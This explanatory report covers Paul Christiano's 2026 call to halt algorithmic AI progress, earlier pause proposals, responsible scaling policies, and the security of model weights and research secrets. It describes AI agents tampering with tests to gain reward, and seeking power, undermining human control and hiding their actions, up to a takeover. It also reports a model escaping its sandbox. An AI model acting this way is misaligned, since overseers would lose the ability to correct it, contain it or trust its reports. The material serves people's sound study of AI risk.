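# Paul Christiano's November 2026 call to pause AI capabilities research

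## What capabilities research is and what a pause could stop

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, called on AI developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect their models and research from theft. He made the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in the episode *Paul Christiano*, released on 16 November. From 9 to 11 November, he had delivered the AI Safety Foundation's *Hinton Lectures 2026* in Toronto.

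Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He still advises the government center, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He spoke to Patel as a private citizen, so his call for a pause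 is not OpenAI's position.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They begin with pre-training, in which they feed a vast body of text and other data to a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next piece of text, and the training program measures how far off the prediction was and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats across trillions of pieces of text. The network's average error on text it has not seen before is its pre-training loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

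Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the same numbers to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

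Reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A pause that covered only pretraining would still allow such gains.

Model weights are the numbers in the network at the end of training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and results that would let another developer build a similar model. A thief who steals only the weights gets the existing model but not the methods for training the next one.

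Companies guard research secrets even when they invite outsiders in. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

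Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more able, rather than safer, more secure or more widely used. Some work advances both capabilities and safety. Reinforcement learning teaches models both to write code and to be honest, and Christiano's RLHF came out of alignment research but also made chatbots far more useful. Anyone who wants to halt capabilities research but not safety research has to sort such work case by case.

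### Effective compute

A developer who wants a more capable model can use more compute, meaning computing power, or can get more out of the compute it has. Better training methods, which give a more capable model from the same amount of computing, go by the name of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), sets out the usual way of putting both on one scale:

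effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which current methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability, compared with methods from a chosen starting date. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and the developer can do as much with its chips as it previously could with twice as many.

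Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. If, for example, physical compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If researchers stop finding better methods and everything else continues, it still quadruples each year. After two years, a developer would have 16 times the effective compute it began with, instead of 144 times. It would need about a year and nine months to make the gain that would otherwise have taken a year. Halting algorithmic progress alone would therefore slow the improvement of models considerably, but not stop it.

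Published estimates are close to these illustrative figures, though they agree far more about compute than about efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about the same rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates that compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year and investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The paper multiplies these two rates by a factor of 3 for algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold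 at OpenAI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Ho's best guess, which also tries to count gains from the training that follows pre-training, is a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The individual estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. Researchers have to fit trends to a handful of data points because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and models soon reach the top score on any given test.

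This uncertainty makes the value of a pause uncertain too. Assuming compute grows fivefold a year, halting algorithmic progress would remove about 30% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency, measured in doublings, if efficiency had been rising twofold a year. The share would be nearly 60% if efficiency had been rising tenfold a year, and about 70% if it had been rising fiftyfold.

All of these figures may also be too low for late 2026. Using OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods lower loss, so the acceleration alone does not show which of the two sped up.

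### When AI does the research

Automated AI research means AI systems building better AI systems by thinking of methods, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the results. It mainly affects algorithmic efficiency, because research can change that quickly. Physical compute needs chips, buildings and electricity, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. A better training method can be used in the very next run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

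An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that occurs because AI does the research. Better methods produce AI researchers that are more capable, or cheaper to run and so more numerous, and these researchers find still better methods. Whether this process speeds up or dies out depends on how much progress each increase in research effort produces. Roughly, if doubling the effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the one before. If it less than doubles efficiency, good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and the process dies out. Some of the estimates that Epoch AI collects are above this threshold and others are below it.

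A shortage of compute could also hold back even a very large staff of AI researchers, because new methods need testing and the value of some is apparent only in large runs. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, adds that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Genewein and colleagues note that self-reinforcing growth like this usually levels off into an S-shaped curve as it meets limits, but that nobody knows where the limits lie for AI research.

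Christiano agrees that the evidence is very uncertain, but he thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of compute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything.

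Christiano thinks the danger comes from how developers train such systems. Reinforcement learning pushes an AI agent to get as much reward as it can, but reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to write good programs, or it might learn to tamper with the tests. He worries that a far more capable agent with the second kind of goal would seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done.

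Christiano calls the end point an AI takeover. In his first Toronto lecture, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined this as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

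### Three different things called a pause

A pause halts specified work until stated conditions are met. People use the word for at least three kinds of halt, which differ in which part of effective compute can keep growing. The growth figures below come from the illustration above.

| What stops | What can continue | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Larger training runs with existing methods | 4 times |
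| Larger training runs | The search for better methods | 3 times |
| All AI development | Use of existing models | None |

Christiano called for a halt to algorithmic progress. Developers could keep buying chips, training bigger models with existing methods, and selling access to them. The halt would remove the fastest-moving part of an intelligence explosion, since AI researchers would contribute no new training methods.

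How much a pause would stop then depends largely on what counts as a training method. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the same is true at the frontier, a pause that froze model design but let developers keep filtering and improving their data would not stop most of the progress. It may not be true there, since Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and they studied only pre-training.

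The illustration also treats compute and efficiency as independent, but they are not quite independent. In an experiment that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Some known methods therefore bring larger efficiency gains as runs grow. A halt to new methods might leave growth somewhat above 4 times a year, and a halt to larger runs might leave it below 3 times a year.

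Stopping larger training runs has a recent precedent at a single company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Large runs are also easier to see than ideas because they occupy big data centers for long periods. That helps with verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

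A limit on compute weakens as methods improve. With efficiency tripling each year, after two years a run at the limit will match what a run nine times larger could have done at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would therefore have to watch a growing share of the world's compute, or a large share from the beginning. Automated AI research would weaken the limit faster.

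Stopping all AI development closes both routes but has the greatest drawbacks. Developers could train no new models, including ones meant to be safer, and much alignment research would lose the systems it needs to study. AI's influence could still grow, because a halt to development does not limit use. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and companies could use the new chips to run more copies of their existing models.

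Developers or governments could also adopt any of these measures partially. Pacing is the usual word for deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress without necessarily halting it, for example by letting the size of training runs double each year instead of quadruple. Either pacing or a pause could apply to one company, one country or everyone. A company or country that holds back alone gives up some of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its rivals.

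## 2023 to 2025: earlier pause proposals and Christiano's preference for conditional commitments

The best-known call for a pause before Christiano's came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

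The institute has since counted 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The proposed halt covered little besides larger training runs. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or take existing systems off the market. Researchers could have kept looking for better training methods. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that developers were using far more hardware than necessary to make up for "incredibly lousy software" and would eventually learn to do the same with much less.

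No pause followed. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate one and had mainly wanted people to feel safe arguing for a slowdown. The letter was more successful at that. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable. At the time, the White House was gathering voluntary safety commitments from companies and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming people. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had cost its organizers credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

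### What Christiano thought of a pause in 2023

In an October 2023 post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that developers did not understand superhuman AI well enough to deploy it without considerable risk, and lacked the security even to train it safely. If protective measures did not improve, he thought the only question was when to pause. He thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately.

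He had in mind a global, long-lasting and enforced pause that also covered making some kinds of computing hardware. He thought this would reduce risk further than even very good company policies, but that it would have major drawbacks and was unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of serious danger.

He was more doubtful about a pause in the West alone that stopped large training runs but not chip production, because AI development might move to countries with laxer rules. Western developers would have more hardware when they resumed, so they would quickly make up the lost ground. But he thought governments should already be adopting rules that would often slow development in practice, such as requiring better security before a company trained a larger model, or limiting how fast effective compute could grow.

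He thought it was defensible to continue in the meantime because he judged the current risk to be low. At the time, he considered a fast transition possible but not likely within a few years. In Patel's first interview with him, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, from the same autumn, Patel asked about AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy output. Christiano took this to mean roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and gave a 15% chance of such AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. People sometimes misread these numbers as forecasts of human-level AI.

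Christiano thought a Dyson sphere by 2030 would require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years, or by about 2027. His chance of human-level AI by 2030 must therefore have been above 15%. He warned that the figures were six to nine months old and "pretty made up", and noticed that other guesses he gave in the same conversation implied something closer to 60% by 2040.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

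Christiano promoted responsible scaling policies (RSPs) instead of an immediate pause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of the level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. The first version of Anthropic's RSP, published in September 2023, shows how these parts fit together.

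The developer first sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to create a specific danger, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer then tests its models as they improve. The tests need to give warning before a model reaches the threshold, so Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

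Each threshold comes with safeguards that the developer must have in place by the time it is reached. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. At the third level, ASL-3, it aimed for security that would make criminals and other non-state groups unlikely to steal its model weights and would let states do so only at significant expense. Finally, the developer promises to stop if the safeguards are not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

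A pause of this kind starts if the danger exceeds what protective measures can handle and ends when those measures are sufficient, rather than on fixed dates. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what should happen if it arrives, and Christiano saw this broad appeal as a major advantage. He also thought that written thresholds would pressure companies to prepare, give outsiders something definite to criticize, and make regulation easier to pass, though he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation. He was not a disinterested judge of Anthropic's policy, since he sat at the time on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board.

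Christiano estimated that a very good RSP could reduce risk perhaps tenfold. One commenter on the post called this "wild", arguing that such policies would probably gain a few years at most, and later put the likely reduction at about 1.25-fold. Christiano replied that his estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI, not action by companies alone.

Patel raised the possibility that a company would announce it had paused because its new model could carry out cyberattacks, and that China would respond by stealing the weights. This problem became central to Christiano's argument in 2026. Christiano answered that developers needed much better security before a leak would be catastrophic, because a leak would undermine their other precautions. He was unsure how RSPs should treat a model whose main danger was that a leak would let others build powerful AI quickly.

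### What became of the promise to stop

Christiano's hope that RSPs would lead to regulation has partly come true. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have moved to require developers to publish such frameworks. The RSP also led Anthropic to build better defenses against misuse, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

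In 2023 Christiano praised Anthropic for naming specific test results that would trigger ASL-3, setting a clear security goal for that level, and promising to define the ASL-4 tests before scaling past ASL-3. Anthropic later loosened all three commitments, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it replaced the preset tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, and dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. In March 2025 it gave up the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Two months later it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. In February 2026 it withdrew the unconditional promise to pause.

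Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly. According to the research organization RAND, the strongest security the old policy might have required was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if only one company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

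Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, though it promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. In a close race with careless rivals, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

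The policy treats theft similarly. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, every frontier developer should be able to stop even the strongest states from stealing dangerous models. It promises to carry out ambitious security research, but not to meet that standard regardless of what others do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now trust no lab's safety promises. Anthropic is not the only company reluctant to stop alone. The head of Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can still hold back without having promised to, as Anthropic did on 30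 November 2026 when it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Christiano partly anticipated this in 2023, when he told Patel that a developer might end up making larger compromises if others were behaving unsafely. He thought it would still be valuable for the developer to publish the stricter standard it would prefer, as a model for regulation. Anthropic now does roughly that in its policy, which lists its own plans in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. But a standard that companies follow only if everyone else does will not produce a pause until someone can enforce it.

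### Karnofsky's doubts about a partial pause

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, reached a similar position for different reasons. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop making AI more capable in general, stop building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and stop the algorithmic research that contributed to larger or better models. He worried that people who campaigned for this would get something much narrower.

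A pause in only some countries might send researchers elsewhere. A temporary ban on large training runs that did not cover chips or methods might lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a fiercer international race. Rules with many loopholes would depend on developers choosing to comply, so the most cautious would stop while the least cautious continued. Lawmakers might also restrict the wrong thing, such as the release of models but not their training.

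Christiano thought a US law against training runs above the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He thought so even if the law did nothing about chips or algorithms, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He thought a similar partial pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably reverse. Both measures leave the same gaps, so his judgment depended mostly on whether the pause would last. He stressed that he had little confidence in either conclusion.

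### The overhang argument

Karnofsky's fear of a sudden burst of progress is an example of the overhang argument. Chips and ideas can accumulate during a pause, and developers can use them all at once when it ends.

Suppose again that physical compute grows fourfold a year, and that governments forbid larger training runs for two years without limiting chip production or research. Developers can adopt better methods throughout, and by the end they have 16 times the computing power they began with. When the ban ends, effective compute can jump 16-fold in a single generation of models, to where it would have been without the ban. Society would have had two more years to prepare, but without the intermediate models from which it might have learned what to prepare for. After a six-month ban like the one proposed in 2023, the jump would be only twofold.

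Christiano thought developers would usually make up some, but not all, of the time lost to a slowdown. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year in 2023, they would later make up six to eight months by making the easy discoveries faster. He thought the remaining delay of four to six months was worth having, because governments and the public were using the time to prepare. But he thought a pause in AI development would do more harm than good if companies kept building chips and data centers throughout it.

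One reply is that chip makers would not keep building at the same rate during a pause. Christiano doubted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, could keep expanding production without the demand that AI development creates. A reader of his post added that AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical example of a hardware overhang. That is weak evidence if few technologies have stopped while their inputs kept growing. The point about demand is stronger, but it depends on the kind of pause, because companies that are still allowed to sell access to existing models will want more chips to run them.

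A pause can also end gradually. Karnofsky imagined a series of small increases in capability with further pauses between them, and Christiano's suggested limit on the growth of effective compute would work similarly. An authority that can enforce a halt can probably enforce a gradual restart. The danger is greatest when a change of government or a country breaking an agreement causes a halt to collapse, because nobody can then control what follows.

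Some people have also used the argument to defend speeding AI up, so that its abilities do not come as a surprise later. Christiano made a version of this case for RLHF, suggesting that people would underestimate AI for longer without it. The AI company Conjecture objected, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, that progress compounds, so a small acceleration now could bring a lethal system much sooner. They disagree about how much of an early change in speed lasts, which Christiano guessed at and Conjecture estimated by assuming that growth stays exponential.

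Chips would stay in use during the halt Christiano called for in 2026, but a backlog of undiscovered methods could still build up. The more capable models trained during the halt might find those methods quickly once it ended.

In 2025, more of the discussion turned to building the ability to halt AI before anyone had decided to use it, including ways for countries to check each other's compliance. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "building the brakes". The Future of Life Institute's first letter had called for a pause of fixed length. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, with about 134,000 signatures, instead calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

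## 2024 to 2026: how easily models and research methods could leak or be stolen

In 2023 Christiano told Patel that developers needed much better security by the time a leak would be catastrophic. How much better depends on who is trying to steal from them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, offers a way to measure this. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company Lahav runs, the report distinguishes 38 ways of attacking a developer and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

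### RAND's five security levels

RAND assigns a security level (SL) according to which attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights, whether over the network or by physically entering its facilities.

| Level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
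| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for Christiano's argument, because he worries most about theft by states. SL5, the top level, is even harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for developers aiming for that level, assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public.

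Outsiders have had a low opinion of developers' security for some time. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had found very weak protection against espionage at some of the top American developers. The firm had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few might be starting on SL4.

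The latest ratings are no higher. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Its account, summarized in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relied on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3 and that stopping a country like China would take far more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk, and that they should have to do more.

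Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Outside reviewers can miss both protections and weaknesses, but Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 supports much of the criticism. The company wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. It still treated sophisticated insiders, and states that use previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. It added that no other frontier developer could stop these attackers either, and that it was investing heavily in doing so. Anthropic and its critics therefore seem to disagree about whether the company has reached SL3, but agree that it has not reached the levels above.

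### How an advance reaches a rival

RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights. A thief can run the stolen model without the developer's safeguards or supervision. The model will fall behind as the developer trains better ones, but its weights can reveal some of the methods used to make it, and a stolen model that could do AI research might help the thief work out the rest. This is why Patel describes Christiano's fear as China stealing a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

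A thief who steals research secrets instead can use them in every model they train afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this kind of theft. It cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much compute as the leader to match its model. If the rival stole the leader's methods and had people who could use them, it could close that gap in its next training run.

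Advances also spread without a break-in. Researchers publish papers, speak at conferences, talk to friends at other companies and change employers. A rival can also copy some of a released model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model to give similar answers. Distillation doesn't give the rival the model's weights or the methods that produced them.

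Companies already complain of distillation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used ChatGPT data to train its R1 model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes what the company called an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities into another model. According to the Florida radio station WDBO, this was the only misuse case in the report that involved Anthropic's newer and more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models.

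Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano's objection to improving algorithms that can be "very loosely diffused even normally" and that a thief could take quickly. Better server security would help with only part of this problem. A developer can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it to itself, and can slow diffusion by no longer publishing, but its researchers can still leave for other companies and take what they know with them.

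### Why research secrets are harder to guard

An illustrative calculation shows how differently weights and methods travel. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds

Copying the weights would take about 22 hours. If the developer limits traffic leaving the servers that hold them to 1 megabit a second, the copy takes about three months, which gives security staff far longer to notice it. A description of a training method that fills a few pages might take up 10 kilobytes, which could be copied in less than a tenth of a second even at that speed. A traffic limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop people from working, and a researcher could memorize the method anyway.

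Weights can also stay on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods, by contrast, exist in code on researchers' own machines, in documents, in messages and in people's heads, and that an outsider can learn them by overhearing a conversation or seeing a screen. They list 44 ways someone could obtain these methods. The experts they consulted thought that spying through people, and exploiting weak procedures or careless staff, would be highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some leaks happen without an attacker, when employees say too much at a conference or over dinner.

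Some advances are less compact. Patel and Han, experimenting with small models, attributed more progress to better data than to better model designs, and a training dataset can be much bigger than a model. Ten trillion pieces of text at four bytes each would fill 40 terabytes, which would take 37 days to copy at 100 megabits a second. But the instructions for selecting and cleaning the text are much shorter, and a thief with its own large collection of text could follow them. Skill may be a better barrier than size, because a written method often leaves out what its inventors learned from failed attempts, and a rival might need time to make it work. Hiring one of the inventors would shorten that time.

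Some of what AI companies know could also do harm outside AI. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole such a discovery might be able to read encrypted data, including data it had already collected but could not decrypt.

### The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

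Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gotten into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code, and could have taken most of the algorithmic work. Two break-ins from the autumn of 2026 fit this description.

The first was at OpenAI, where three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got in with the help of one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They reached OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code (Deutscher, September 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). Patel brought up this case in the interview.

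In October a security startup, Cathedral, said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had gained limited access. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report flaws, according to Laranjeira (2026) in *Hackers entraram nos sistemas da criadora do Claude*.

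AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. The company said Cathedral had not accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access that day.

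Christiano's claim that the intruders could have taken most of the algorithmic work is more convincing for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Shared code is an obvious place to find a developer's methods. Slack messages can also contain them, since researchers discuss their results there. But Cathedral entered systems for sales, staffing and IT, and Anthropic says no source code was exposed. Christiano may have had better information than journalists did, particularly about OpenAI, where he sits on the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

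Neither case shows that a small team could steal a frontier model's weights. They are better evidence about the theft of research secrets, which takes less access and time. They also suggest that attackers are improving. RAND drew up its levels in 2024, before a team of three could use AI this capable. As AI helps weaker attackers do what only stronger ones could before, a developer can drop to a lower level without changing its defenses.

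Someone can also misuse a model without stealing anything. In April 2026 Anthropic learned, only from an outside tip, that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the improper access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or broke into its core networks.

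### Signs that security is better than Christiano suggests

A developer at SL3 can keep out organized criminals, so its security is better than the phrase "extremely unsophisticated actors" implies. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the intrusion, and the company says its code and weights stayed out of reach. A company that invites outsiders to attack it will have more embarrassing break-ins to report, so public incidents are a poor guide to which developer is the least secure.

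Both companies are also putting more effort into defense. By July 2025 OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more thoroughly, SiliconANGLE reported, citing the *Financial Times*. Constantin (2026) wrote in November 2026, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that the developers were recruiting from US intelligence agencies and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. In the same article, the head of Strider, which tracks state espionage, said that foreign spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

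These measures are evidence of effort more than of results. Most of them preceded the ratings published in December 2026, which still put both companies at about SL3. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team said that companies were doing badly against the most determined states, but that this was one of the more solvable problems in AI safety. The speaker thought it remained unsolved partly because of poor incentives.

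### What stronger security would take

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for research secrets, which match the attackers on RAND's original scale. The lowest two consist of good practice that adds little work and that many frontier developers may already follow. At the third, a company formally classifies its information, divides its networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another, looks for employees who might be stealing, and checks its suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers could probably begin all of this now and still operate as recognizable companies.

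Under the fourth and fifth levels, which are meant to defend against states, staff might need vetting to government standards and might face limits on their travel and on whom they can talk to. They might work in isolated rooms, shielded to stop outsiders from picking up signals from electronic equipment. Some of this may be impossible without government help.

Every level above the first relies mainly on compartmentalization, which means each person sees only what their own job requires. Fewer people then know enough to give away a complete method, and an intruder who gets into one account learns less. But researchers also learn less from each other. They may unknowingly repeat a colleague's failed experiment, or spend days on a fault that someone in another compartment could have explained in a minute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research secrets to hurt productivity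 more than protecting weights, since a company can secure the weights file without restricting everyday conversation.

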